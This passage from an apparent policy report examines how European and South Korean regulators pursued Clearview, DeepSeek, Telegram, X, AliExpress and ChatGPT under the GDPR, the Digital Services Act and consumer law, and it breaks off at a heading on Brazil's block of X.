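### Did the fines keep Clearview out of Europe?

The Greek regulator never expected to collect the fine. Two sources told Solomon that it had considered a reprimand but chose a €20 million fine to show how seriously it took the case, and an official called this a strategy of "name and shame". The strategy seems to have had little effect on similar companies. PimEyes, a face search service believed to be registered in Belize, still operates and denies that it processes biometric data.

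A better argument for the fines is that they may have helped keep Clearview out of the European market. The company had already found users there. At least five British law enforcement bodies ran 721 trial searches, according to Linklaters' *UK*, and Travers Smith names the Metropolitan Police and the Ministry of Defence among its former clients. By the time the ICO imposed its fine, Clearview said it did no business in the UK. TechSpot's *UK privacy watchdog fines Clearview £7.5 million and orders database purge* says it had left under pressure. In the EU, Solomon found that people could apparently open Clearview's tool only by disguising their location.

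But Clearview withdrew before anyone had fined it. It told the Garante that it had closed its European trial accounts in March 2020, nearly two years before the Italian decision, because of complaints it had received through European authorities. If so, early inquiries changed the company's conduct in a way that later fines could not, perhaps because it still hoped to do business in Europe and wanted to avoid a dispute.

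The pattern was similar in Canada. Clearview described the country as a natural place to expand because it is close to the American market, and said it had stopped all processing there after the Canadian privacy commissioners opened proceedings. The company had an interest in saying so, since it was trying to convince the Garante that it had no plans abroad. It has not fully accepted the Canadian authorities' position, and has challenged in court an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner.

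The fines could still discourage Clearview from returning to Europe. The four EU fines and the French penalty total €95.7 million, and if Clearview opened a Paris office or invoiced a European police force, the authorities would have something to seize. Silicon UK concluded in 2022 that the European actions strictly limited what Clearview could offer outside the United States, even if nobody could collect the fines. But Clearview has other reasons to stay away. Blocking European users supports its argument that European law does not apply, and the company has turned to US federal contracts.

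Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. No European police force could now lawfully use a system to build such a database. The ban applies to putting these systems on the EU market or into service there, and to using them, so a company that scrapes from New York and sells only to American agencies would again argue that the law does not cover it.

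Staying out of the EU market does little to protect the people in Clearview's photographs. When Clearview told the Dutch authority that it served only agencies outside the EU, Wolfsen answered, "That's bad enough," according to Fortune. The Dutch police are less likely to look up a Dutch student whose picture Clearview collected in 2019, but an American immigration officer can still do so.

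## DeepSeek in Italy, Greece, Germany and South Korea

The Chinese company DeepSeek still had users across Europe when regulators first wrote to it in January 2025, and it kept most of its service running there, whereas Clearview had closed its European accounts before anyone fined it. DeepSeek also resembles the chatbot company in country A more closely than Clearview does. It develops its own models, stores its users' data in China and has no offices elsewhere. Anyone can use its chatbot for free on a website or in an app.

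### Italy's ban

Italians had been able to use DeepSeek's website since November 2023. Regulators took little notice until the company's app, released worldwide on 15 January 2025, overtook ChatGPT in the download charts later that month. Andrews reports in *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances* that the consumer group Euroconsumers raised concerns in Italy first because the Garante had already taken action against other AI companies.

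On 28 January the Garante wrote to two DeepSeek companies, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing. According to Garante Privacy's *IA* (2025), the Garante asked which personal data they collected, where the data came from, what they used it for and whether they stored it in China. It also asked what they had trained their models on, including whether they had scraped personal data from the web.

The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that the authority checked and found the app gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but that the website still opened and existing users could log in. The site displayed a message attributing problems with new registrations to "large-scale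 malicious attacks".

The Garante found that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy. On 30 January, two days after its first letter, it banned both companies from processing those people's data. The ban took effect as soon as they received it, and the Garante warned of fines and criminal penalties for ignoring it.

Most of the breaches the Garante listed were visible from outside the company. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English, did not give a legal basis for each use of data, and stated that the company kept the data in China. DeepSeek also had no EU representative. But the Garante learned nothing about the training data.

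### Why the website stayed open

The ban was an order to DeepSeek, and only DeepSeek could carry it out. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, reports that the Garante then wrote to an association of Italian internet providers to point out the breach. It did not ask them to block the site, because the Italian law requiring providers to block illegal gambling and pirated football had no equivalent for breaches of data protection law. The association said it was open to discussion but blocked nothing. Its members did not include TIM, WindTre or Fastweb, three of the largest providers, so even a voluntary block would have left many Italians with access.

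The Garante hoped for help from the communications authority, AGCom, which has more powers over online services, or for a new law from parliament. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) found the ban still in force at the end of January 2026, and the Garante does not seem to have lifted it since.

The website apparently kept working throughout. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the ban, officials at another Italian authority typed "Ciao, come stai?" into the chatbot, and it replied in Italian.

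### A second Italian authority

Those officials worked for Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law. In April 2025 it had opened a case because it suspected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that chatbots sometimes produce. The existing warning said just that answers were "for reference only", and it appeared in English even when someone had asked a question in Italian.

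DeepSeek took this case seriously, though not at once. Its first recorded step was a request in late August to see the file. In September it attended a hearing, answered the authority's questions and offered a set of commitments through the Milan office of the law firm Fieldfisher, whose letter appears in AGCM's *DeepSeek/Informativa su "allucinazioni"* (2025). The authority made the commitments binding on 16 December. The decision, by AGCM (2025), lists them:

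- a permanent warning in Italian, below the chat box and on the registration page, that answers may be inaccurate;
- a further warning inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance;
- terms of use in Italian, shown automatically to visitors with Italian internet addresses;
- work on the models to reduce hallucinations, through cleaner training data, further training and better use of outside sources.

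In return, the authority closed the case without finding an infringement. It can fine DeepSeek between €10,000 and €10 million for breaking the commitments, though it would have to collect the money from a company with no presence in Italy. The warnings were in place by the end of April 2026, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026).

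Of the proceedings against DeepSeek, this one is closest to the case of the chatbot that recommends wrong doses. The authority had no power to enter the company's premises, but it obtained a warning on medical answers and a promise to improve the model itself. Anyone in Italy can check that the warning appears. The improvement is much harder to check because the decision sets no target for reducing hallucinations and no method for measuring them.

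The commitments also seem inconsistent with the Garante's ban. The Garante had forbidden DeepSeek to process the data of people in Italy, but another Italian authority secured better terms for the same people as users. To show them Italian terms, DeepSeek has to recognise their internet addresses, so it could also block them.

### Greece and the representative

In Greece, the digital rights group Homo Digitalis asked the data protection authority on 30 January 2025 to investigate DeepSeek. The authority opened an investigation on its own initiative the following week. On 21 May it issued an interim ruling that required DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative. DeepSeek reported on 28 May that it had appointed Prighter, the Viennese firm that also sells representation under the AI Act.

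This was just under four months after the Italian ban, which had listed the same breach. The Luxembourg authority had also complained about it in February, and German authorities had opened a joint investigation that initially looked at the same question. DeepSeek may have been preparing the appointment for some time, but the timing suggests the Greek ruling prompted it. Christakis and Raj conclude that authorities may get faster results from enforcing a clear-cut duty with a specific remedy than from a broad investigation.

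It is unclear whether the Greek authority closed its whole investigation into DeepSeek. Digital Policy Alert's *Hellenic Data Protection Authority closed investigation into DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence application* dates the closure to 29 May, the day after DeepSeek's report. Christakis and Raj write that the authority closed only the part concerning the representative. If it closed the whole investigation, it obtained a representative's address in Vienna without deciding whether DeepSeek's use of Greeks' data was lawful.

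The appointment did not give DeepSeek a lead authority, so every other European regulator could still act. Berlin's did so a month later.

### Berlin's notices to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025 the Berlin data protection authority gave DeepSeek three choices: remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending data there. DeepSeek did none of these.

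On 27 June the authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the DSA. Article 16 requires companies that host other people's content, including app stores, to let anyone report material they consider illegal. The report, called a notice, must identify the material and explain why it is illegal. The host must then decide what to do, carefully and without undue delay, and tell the sender its decision.

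The host does not have to agree with a notice, but ignoring one can expose it to liability. Under the DSA, a host is normally not liable for illegal content that it does not know about. A notice can give it that knowledge, but only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. If the host then leaves the content online, it may lose its protection.

An authority's notice therefore has much the same legal force as one from an ordinary user. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) described its notice as the use of a right to report content, and said Apple and Google had to decide how to respond. A binding order to the app stores would have needed another legal basis, because the GDPR's powers are aimed at companies that process the data in question, and neither Apple nor Google handles what people type into DeepSeek's chatbot.

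Christakis reports in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that both companies declined to remove the app. It was still in their German stores in January 2026, and no further measure by the Berlin authority seems to have become public since. Even if the companies had removed the app, Germans could still have used the website.

Christakis and Raj object that such notices leave private companies to judge complicated GDPR disputes, and that the app could disappear in one member state and remain in another. The first objection seems stronger. App stores routinely decide which apps to accept, but here a public authority had reached a conclusion about DeepSeek and left it to Apple and Google to act on it. If a removal had been unjustified, DeepSeek would have had to challenge an app store's commercial decision rather than an official order that a court could review.

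#### Did DeepSeek "transfer" the data?

The Berlin authority relied on Article 46(1) of the GDPR. Because the EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, a company may normally transfer personal data there only with safeguards that protect people to a standard equivalent to the EU's. The authority said DeepSeek had offered no convincing evidence of such protection, given how much access Chinese authorities have to companies' data.

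Christakis doubts that this rule applies. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a transfer occurs only when a sender that is subject to the GDPR for the processing passes the data to another company or body outside the European Economic Area. A user in Berlin who types a question into DeepSeek's chatbot sends it straight to a company in China, and no company in Europe exports it. The EDPB uses this kind of direct collection as the first example in its guidelines and concludes that the rules on transfers do not apply.

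The authority has a possible answer in its press release, which states that DeepSeek passes data to "Chinese data processors", meaning other companies that handle the data on DeepSeek's behalf. If DeepSeek collects a question in China and then hands it to a separate company there, the second step looks much more like a transfer than the first. South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had done this with Korean users' questions. The German press release does not identify the processors or describe what they received, so it is hard to tell how much of the German data this argument would cover.

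Even if Christakis is right, DeepSeek would still have to comply with the rest of the GDPR, including its rules on security and on the legal basis for using data. The Garante had avoided the problem by relying on the security rules when it objected to storage in China. But the doubt was important for Apple and Google, which could reasonably say that the illegality was not obvious from the notice. If so, the notice would not have affected their protection from liability.

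### South Korea's ten weeks

South Korea's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, began much as the Garante had. On 31 January 2025 it emailed questions to DeepSeek, which had no representative in the country. It soon found that the company was sending users' data, including what they typed, to other firms without telling users or asking for their consent. One of these firms was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

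DeepSeek did not dispute that Korean law applied. It admitted that it had failed to consider the law when it launched its service worldwide, and on 15 February it followed the commission's recommendation to remove the app from Korean stores. People who already had the app could still use it, although some reports called the removal a ban. For a few weeks, DeepSeek's position in Korea was very similar to its position in Italy.

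The difference lies in what came next. DeepSeek appointed a local representative in February and made a series of changes, which Christakis and Raj describe:

- On 17 March it gave users a way to keep their questions out of its training data.
- On 28 March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean, which explained how it deleted data and whom users could contact.
- On 10 April it stopped new transfers of users' questions to Volcano Engine.
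- During the inspection it also introduced an age check, since its terms excluded children under 14 but nothing had prevented them from registering, and it fixed several security faults.

The commission published its findings on 24 April. It told DeepSeek to delete the questions it had passed on, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, and keep the Korean policy available. DeepSeek accepted on 28 April and put the app back in the stores the same day, just over ten weeks after removing it. Such recommendations have the force of binding orders once a company accepts them. DeepSeek had 60 days to report on its compliance, and the commission planned at least two inspections a year. The commission does not seem to have suspended the app again.

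From Seoul, the commission could test the age check and read the new policy, but it could not easily confirm that DeepSeek had deleted data from servers in China or that the setting for training data worked. It also had to take the company's word that it had never collected the rhythm of users' keystrokes, which can help identify a person. The original privacy policy said that DeepSeek collected this data, but the company said it had written that before deciding what to collect.

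### Why South Korea got more

Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek cooperated more in Korea because the regulator had a record of tough enforcement, Korean law made foreign companies more accountable, and the Korean market mattered more to DeepSeek than any single European one.

In a case about the payment company Kakao Pay, the commission had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. But the Garante was also known to be strict, which is why Euroconsumers chose it. It had banned ChatGPT in 2023 until OpenAI made changes, and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. There is also little reason to think a Chinese court would enforce a Korean order more readily than an Italian one.

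The timing of Korea's rules weakens the argument about accountability. Christakis and Raj cite a rule that requires foreign companies with a Korean business unit to appoint that unit, rather than an outside firm, as their representative. Korea strengthened this rule in April 2025, about two months after DeepSeek appointed a representative there. DeepSeek also told the Italian competition authority that it had no offices outside China, so it apparently had no Korean unit to appoint. The AI Basic Act, which has its own provisions on domestic agents, came into force only in January 2026. Andrews suggested at the time that having a representative gave the Korean commission more leverage than European authorities had. This is possible, but DeepSeek may equally have appointed one because it had already decided to cooperate.

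The market may well have mattered, but Christakis and Raj give no figures for DeepSeek's users or income in Korea, and the EU as a whole is a far larger market.

The contrast with Korea is also less sharp than it appears, because European authorities had some success. DeepSeek added a section for European users to its privacy policy on 14 February 2025, the day before it withdrew the app in Korea. It complied with the Greek ruling in a week and negotiated with the Italian competition authority. Whether an authority succeeded seems to have depended on what it asked for.

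| Authority | Main demand | DeepSeek's response |
|---|---|---|
| Garante, Italy | Stop processing the data of people in Italy | Removed the app from Italian stores but kept the website open |
| Greek data protection authority | Appoint an EU representative | Appointed one within a week |
| Berlin data protection authority | Remove the apps, stop sending data to China, or prove equivalent protection there | Did not comply |
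| Italian competition authority | Warn users properly about hallucinations | Offered commitments about five months after the case opened |
| South Korean commission | Inform users, limit data sharing, check ages | Made the changes and returned to the app stores after ten weeks |

DeepSeek made changes that did not require it to give up a market or move its servers. Berlin's demand was much harder to meet, because no company can change how much access the Chinese state has to data in China. DeepSeek could have stored Germans' data in Europe, but for a firm with reportedly fewer than 200 employees, this would have been a bigger undertaking than writing a new privacy policy. The Korean commission does not appear to have asked for anything similar.

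The Korean commission also offered to let DeepSeek put its app back in the stores once it had made the changes. DeepSeek might have obtained a similar deal in Italy, since the Garante kept its investigation open and had restored access to ChatGPT after OpenAI cooperated. But DeepSeek had less reason to seek one while Italians could still reach its website. Admitting in January 2025 that the GDPR applied would also have exposed it to claims from authorities across Europe, whereas admitting that Korean law applied involved only one regulator.

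Five proceedings against one company cannot settle the matter. The Korean demands were also substantial, since DeepSeek had to change how it trained its models and shared data. At least one of those changes seems to have reached Europe too. Christakis and Raj wrote in January 2026 that the European version lacked a clear way to opt out of training, but an article by Christakis alone says that the privacy policy gives EU users that right and that the terms mention a setting for it.

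### Warnings, and governments as customers

Many other authorities looked into DeepSeek but achieved less. Ireland's regulator requested information on 29 January 2025 and had published nothing further a year later. France, Croatia, Poland and several others asked questions or opened inquiries. In February 2025 the EDPB widened its task force on ChatGPT to cover AI companies generally.

Some regulators warned users instead. Luxembourg's regulator told people never to enter personal or confidential data in the online chatbot, and the Lithuanian regulator suggested not using it at all or being extremely careful. The Dutch authority pointed out that anyone who uploaded a document about other people might be sending those people's data to China without their knowledge. Regulators can issue warnings without the provider's cooperation, but a warning protects only the users who follow it, not people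 whose data someone else uploads.

Governments have had more control over their own computers. Australia, Taiwan, the Czech Republic and others banned DeepSeek from official devices, mainly for fear of espionage. The United States has gone furthest. *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an order, published on 20 October 2026, that requires civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. The order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, so a software firm that wants federal customers has a reason to avoid DeepSeek everywhere. Like the Dutch warning to Clearview's potential customers, the order is directed at buyers, so it does not prevent an American from using the chatbot at home.

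In February 2025, two lawyers asked the Delhi High Court to ban DeepSeek for everyone in India. That October, the court asked the government how it planned to deal with the risks, and no ban seems to have followed.

### What the usage figures can show

Christakis and Raj conclude that regulation held DeepSeek back in the West but not elsewhere. They cite an American government evaluation which found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after January 2025. These downloads are mostly of interest to developers who run or adapt the models on their own machines. The Italian ban and the Berlin notices concerned the chatbot, so the figure is almost no evidence of whether they worked.

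Microsoft's estimates, published in January 2026, are more relevant because they cover usage by country. They put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Its share was between 11% and 18% in several African countries and low in Europe and North America. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has an interest in drawing attention to Chinese rivals, although this does not make the estimates wrong.

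The pattern has explanations that have little to do with data protection. American services are restricted or unavailable in Belarus, Cuba and Russia. In some regions DeepSeek comes installed on Huawei phones, and a free chatbot appeals to people who cannot afford a subscription. Europeans have many alternatives, and DeepSeek's share was low across the continent even though only Italy had banned it. Bad publicity and employers' bans may also have deterred people, but the figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

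A better test would compare Italy with Spain, where the app stayed in the stores, before and after 30 January 2025. If visits to DeepSeek's website held steady in both countries while app use fell only in Italy, that would suggest that removing the app, rather than the order itself, reduced use. Korea would be a second test, since new downloads stopped there for ten weeks and then resumed. Christakis and Raj give no such figures.

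The Italian ban was meant to protect people in Italy, so DeepSeek's growth in Ethiopia or Russia doesn't mean it failed. But that growth weakens the threat an Italian regulator can make, because a company with many users elsewhere can more easily do without Italy. DeepSeek also earns little from Italians who use its free chatbot.

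## The Digital Services Act against foreign platforms: Telegram and X

When the Berlin authority notified Apple and Google about DeepSeek, it used a part of the Digital Services Act (DSA) that is open to anyone. The DSA gives regulators much stronger powers, including large fines, daily penalties and, in extreme cases, a court order restricting access to a service. It applies to companies that offer services in the EU for carrying, storing or finding other people's content, wherever those companies are based. Regulators have used it against Telegram, a messaging company in Dubai with no EU establishment, and against X, which has an Irish company.

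### A representative who can be liable

Article 13 requires a provider with no establishment in the EU to appoint a legal representative in one of the member states where it offers its service. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, the provider must give the representative "necessary powers and sufficient resources" to cooperate with the authorities and comply with their decisions. This goes further than the AI Act, whose representatives mostly check, keep and hand over documents.

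The representative can also be liable for the provider's breaches, but Article 13 does not specify when or for how much. If a member state applied the DSA's limit of 6% of the provider's worldwide turnover to representatives, a small firm could face a fine many times its own income and would go bankrupt long before paying it in full.

### Which authority is in charge

Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator responsible for the DSA. Article 56 determines which of them supervises a service.

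| Type of service | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Main establishment in the EU | The member state where that establishment is |
| No establishment, but a representative | The member state where the representative is |
| Neither | Any member state |
| More than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated it as "very large" | The Commission alone for the extra duties of very large services; the Commission or the responsible member state for the rest |

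Under the DSA, a company that appoints a representative therefore deals with one national regulator instead of 27, a benefit it would not get under the GDPR. It can also choose that regulator, because it may place its representative in any member state where it offers its service. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny could pick a country with a small or inexperienced regulator.

Other countries can put some pressure on the chosen regulator. If Spain's coordinator suspects that a service is breaking the DSA and harming users in Spain, it can ask the responsible coordinator to look into the matter and reply within two months, as the DSA requires. If no reply comes, or if the board of national coordinators disagrees with the reply, the board can refer the matter to the Commission. The Commission can then ask the responsible coordinator to reconsider, but it cannot take over the case of a service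 that the DSA does not class as "very large".

If a company has no representative, any coordinator may act against it after notifying the others, who then may not open proceedings for the same breach. This avoids the multiple investigations possible under the GDPR, but it doesn't ensure that any coordinator will investigate, and a coordinator may prefer to leave an unreachable company to somebody else. Missing representatives were still on the agenda of the coordinators' legal working group in 2025, according to the *Annual Activity Report on the application of the Digital Services Act* by BIPT, Belgium's postal and telecoms regulator and its Digital Services Coordinator.

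### Daily penalties and restricted access

The Commission can fine a very large service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA, and up to 1% for giving false information or refusing an inspection. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day until the company obeys. At the maximum rate, these penalties total more than the largest possible fine after 438 days. National coordinators have similar powers over the services they supervise.

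A company with nothing in the EU may ignore these sums, as Clearview ignored its GDPR fines. For such cases, Article 51 allows a coordinator to ask a court to restrict access to the service temporarily. The conditions are strict:

- The coordinator has used all its other powers, and the breach continues.
- The breach causes serious harm that no other power under EU or national law can prevent.
- The coordinator has told the company's management to adopt and carry out an action plan, and the management has not done enough.
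- The breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

The coordinator must also give interested parties at least two weeks to comment. The restriction lasts four weeks. The court may let the coordinator extend it by four-week periods, up to a maximum number that the court sets.

Once the Commission has exhausted its own powers, it can ask the responsible national coordinator under Article 82 to seek a court order, but it cannot go to court itself. For X, this would be the Irish coordinator and an Irish court. The articles do not specify whether such an order would apply outside the court's own country. An Irish judge could order Irish internet access providers to block a site, but a provider in Portugal might reasonably wait for a Portuguese order.

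The crime requirement rules out this route for most breaches of the DSA. It would also make it hard to block the chatbot that recommends wrong doses, even if the DSA applied to it, because a prosecutor would have to regard the company's carelessness as criminal. The EU's general law on product checks, which the AI Act extends to AI systems, requires a serious risk but not a crime, so it seems the better basis for blocking a dangerous chatbot.

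### Telegram's representative in Brussels

Telegram has appointed European Digital Services Representative (EDSR), a Belgian company, as its legal representative in the EU. Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* lists EDSR's street address, email address and telephone number, and the languages authorities can write in (English or French). The Commission confirmed to the European Parliament that appointing a Belgian representative makes the Belgian coordinator responsible for Telegram.

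Belgium was not ready to supervise Telegram when the DSA began to apply to services of its size in February 2024. It completed BIPT's formal appointment only in January 2025, after its federal government and language communities had agreed how to divide the work. BIPT was monitoring Telegram in the meantime. While the appointment was pending, Babel's *A regulator will appear in the EU* quoted the data rights agency AWO, which expected Telegram to be extremely difficult to supervise because no platform cooperates less with governments.

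#### How many users?

BIPT is in charge only while Telegram has fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Above that number, the Commission could designate it as a very large platform, with extra duties such as assessing its service's risks and paying for independent audits. Telegram reported 41 million users for the six months to February 2024, and the Commission said it was examining the figure, according to Silicon UK's *EU Eyes Telegram User Numbers As It Nears Regulatory Threshold*.

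Whether Telegram has enough users to be a very large platform under the DSA depends partly on who counts as a user. Telegram combines private messages with public channels that anyone can follow, and the DSA's rules for online platforms concern content that reaches the public. Someone who uses Telegram only to write to relatives may therefore not count. BIPT told Kroet (2024) that different ways of counting active users produce different numbers, but that it had received none above the threshold of 45 million. By the end of 2025, Telegram had still not come under the Commission's supervision, and no very large platform was based in Belgium.

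Under the DSA, platforms count their own users and must publish the figure every six months. A regulator can ask how a platform calculated its figure, and BIPT sent questions about this during 2025. BIPT would struggle to check the answers without access to Telegram's records. It can inspect business premises in Belgium, but an inspector at EDSR's office would probably find correspondence with authorities rather than user data.

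#### What Belgium has obtained

In 2024 BIPT received one order to act against illegal content. It came from Estonia's coordinator, and a summary from the European Audiovisual Observatory suggests that it concerned Telegram. In 2025 coordinators in other member states forwarded eight orders about a single provider with a representative in Belgium. BIPT does not name the provider, but Telegram seems most likely. Four were orders to act against illegal content and four were orders to provide information about users. In some cases the provider had already acted when BIPT looked into the order. In three cases BIPT sent the provider further questions.

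BIPT also dealt with three complaints itself that year and asked the provider concerned for information. It passed the other 62 to coordinators in Ireland, the Netherlands and Lithuania. These numbers are very small for a service with tens of millions of European users, and BIPT does not seem to have fined Telegram under the DSA.

Authorities have been far more active under a separate EU law on terrorist content, which lets them order a platform to remove such material within an hour. Kroet (2025), in *Belgian watchdog checking Telegram for EU anti-terror compliance*, reported that BIPT had received more than 450 of these orders against Telegram and was checking whether the company complied with the law. A precise demand with a short deadline, such as an order to remove one video, is easier to enforce than the DSA's broader duties.

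Telegram's representative has given European authorities an address and settled which regulator is responsible, but there is little evidence that this changed how Telegram runs its service. The clearest change came after French police arrested the company's founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024. The following month, Telegram announced that it would give authorities the IP addresses and phone numbers of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. The arrest was part of a French criminal investigation unrelated to the DSA.

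### X fights the fine and changes its service

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. It found three breaches. X had sold blue "verified" badges without properly checking who bought them, which could mislead other users. Its public database of advertisements lacked information that researchers need to detect scams, and X had prevented researchers from collecting publicly visible data on the site.

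X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, and the Commission replied that it was ready to defend its decision (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The court does not seem to have ruled, and it is unclear whether X has paid. A court challenge does not automatically suspend an EU fine, though companies often provide a bank guarantee until the case is over.

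X nevertheless proposed changes to its service to remedy the breaches, and the Commission accepted them on 15 July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) calls the changes an action plan.

The DSA requires such a plan when a very large platform breaks the extra duties that apply only to services of its size, such as those on advertising databases and researchers' access. The company must commit to an independent audit of the changes. The national coordinators then have a month to give their opinion, and the Commission has another month to decide whether the plan is sufficient. If the company submits no plan, or does not carry it out properly, the Commission can impose daily penalties. X could therefore dispute the €120 million fine in court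 for years, but it could not delay the changes that long without risking further penalties.

X's presence in Europe explains its compliance better than the threat of restricted access does. The Commission could not have obtained a restriction over the three breaches, because none involved a crime that threatened anyone's life or safety. But EU treaties make the Commission's fines enforceable through the courts of the member states, so the Commission could collect from X's Irish company without going to an American court. X also earns money from European advertisers and subscribers, who might leave a platform in open conflict with the EU. These two pressures are hard to separate, because a company with a business worth protecting in Europe usually has assets there too.

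X's presence in the EU did not make the process quick. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and accepted the action plan more than two and a half years later, whereas South Korea's regulator obtained changes from DeepSeek, which had no office in the country, in about three months. The Commission must disclose its preliminary findings, give the company access to the file and prepare a decision that can withstand a court challenge, while DeepSeek did not contest the Korean findings.

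### Grok and the missing risk assessment

The Commission's other case against X concerns Grok, the AI chatbot built into the platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that Grok generated and that spread on X.

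In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, and then opened a formal investigation. The order preserved evidence but did not require X to change the chatbot. To force a change quickly, the Commission would have needed to order interim measures under Article 70, which require urgency, a risk of serious damage to users and prima facie evidence of a breach. It does not seem to have ordered any, although few cases appear to fit these conditions better.

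One possible reason is that X restricted Grok's image editing that same month, which made the matter less urgent. Other governments were also putting pressure on X, and some had blocked Grok altogether, so the restriction cannot be credited to the EU alone. The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, with no finding on whether X had broken the law.

Very large platforms must assess the risks of their services every year and take steps to reduce them. Vergnolle examined X's three reports and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Outsiders learned more from leaked internal documents, which suggested that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

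X could argue that Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle, who studied the legal and technical links between the two, identified three variants of Grok and argues that it is either part of X or a "related system" that X's risk assessment must also cover. This seems right for the chatbot that answers posts on X, since it publishes its pictures directly on the platform. It is less obvious for a version that people use on Grok's own website.

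If the Commission accepts this argument, it could regulate an AI model through the platform that carries it. X's Irish company would have to answer for Grok's risks, wherever the model's engineers work. A foreign developer with no European office might also have to give test results to a large platform that wanted to use its model, because the platform would need them for its own risk assessment. This approach would not help with a chatbot available only on the developer's own site.

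Vergnolle also asks whether Europe needed its new ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent, or should have enforced the DSA more vigorously. The DSA's duty to assess and reduce risks applies only to very large services, while the ban also covers a small company whose only product is a "nudify" app. But the ban will be hard to enforce if that company is abroad. The Commission has not yet decided even the Grok case, though it can enforce the DSA against X.

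### AliExpress and binding commitments

The online marketplace AliExpress belongs to the Chinese group Alibaba and deals with European regulators through a company in the Netherlands. The Commission opened proceedings against AliExpress in March 2024 because it suspected the company of doing too little to keep illegal products, such as fake medicines, off its site. AliExpress promised to improve how it detects illegal products, identifies its traders, handles complaints and gives researchers access to data, and the Commission made these commitments binding in June 2025.

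Once commitments are binding, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its turnover for breaking them. It only has to show that the company did not do what it promised, which is usually easier than proving that a whole risk management system is inadequate. The Commission can also reopen the case if it discovers that the company gave it misleading information.

AliExpress agreed to specific improvements, but these settled only part of the dispute. On the same day, the Commission reached the preliminary view that the company had broken its duty to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products, partly because it devoted too few resources to checking them and did not consistently penalise traders who repeatedly broke the rules.

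The Commission could negotiate with the Dutch company and fine it, but AliExpress also depends on moving goods through Europe. Its parcels have to pass through European customs, where authorities can stop them if the company doesn't cooperate, and it needs warehouses and delivery firms to get them to customers. A chatbot's answers don't go through customs or need physical delivery, so a Chinese AI company with as many European customers could operate with far less exposure to European enforcement.

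### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The additional duties apply from January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). They include assessing and reducing risks to users' physical and mental well-being, which would cover wrong medical advice.

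Legislators did not have chatbots in mind when they wrote the DSA, and the Commission based ChatGPT's designation on its ability to search the web. OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users of the search function, more than three times the threshold for designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these are only some of ChatGPT's users, because the chatbot often answers without searching. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", as Vergnolle does with Grok. If the Commission disagrees, OpenAI might have to assess the risk of a wrong drug dose that ChatGPT found on a website but not of one that the model made up.

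Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the designation gives outside researchers a right to request data from OpenAI. Those researchers could study how ChatGPT chooses its sources or how it affects users' mental health, and their findings would give the Commission evidence beyond the company's own reports.

OpenAI is easy to reach because it has an Irish company and was already publishing reports under the DSA. The designation may matter more as a precedent for foreign chatbots. The Commission had treated ChatGPT as a search engine since 2024, when only the DSA's general duties applied to it. If the same reasoning holds for smaller services, the chatbot company in country A would need a legal representative under Article 13 as soon as it added web search and offered it to Europeans. If the chatbot answered only from what the model had learned in training, the DSA might not apply to it.

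## Blocking a service until its owner complies: X in Brazil and Grok in Southeast Asia

The EU's DSA allows a court to restrict access to a service only as a last resort. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X in August 2024, less than three weeks after X missed its first deadline, and kept it blocked until the company had obeyed the court's orders and paid R$28.6 million (about $5.2 million) in fines. In January 2026, three governments in Southeast Asia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is also available on X, and restored access within about three weeks in return for promises.

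### How X left Brazil and came back

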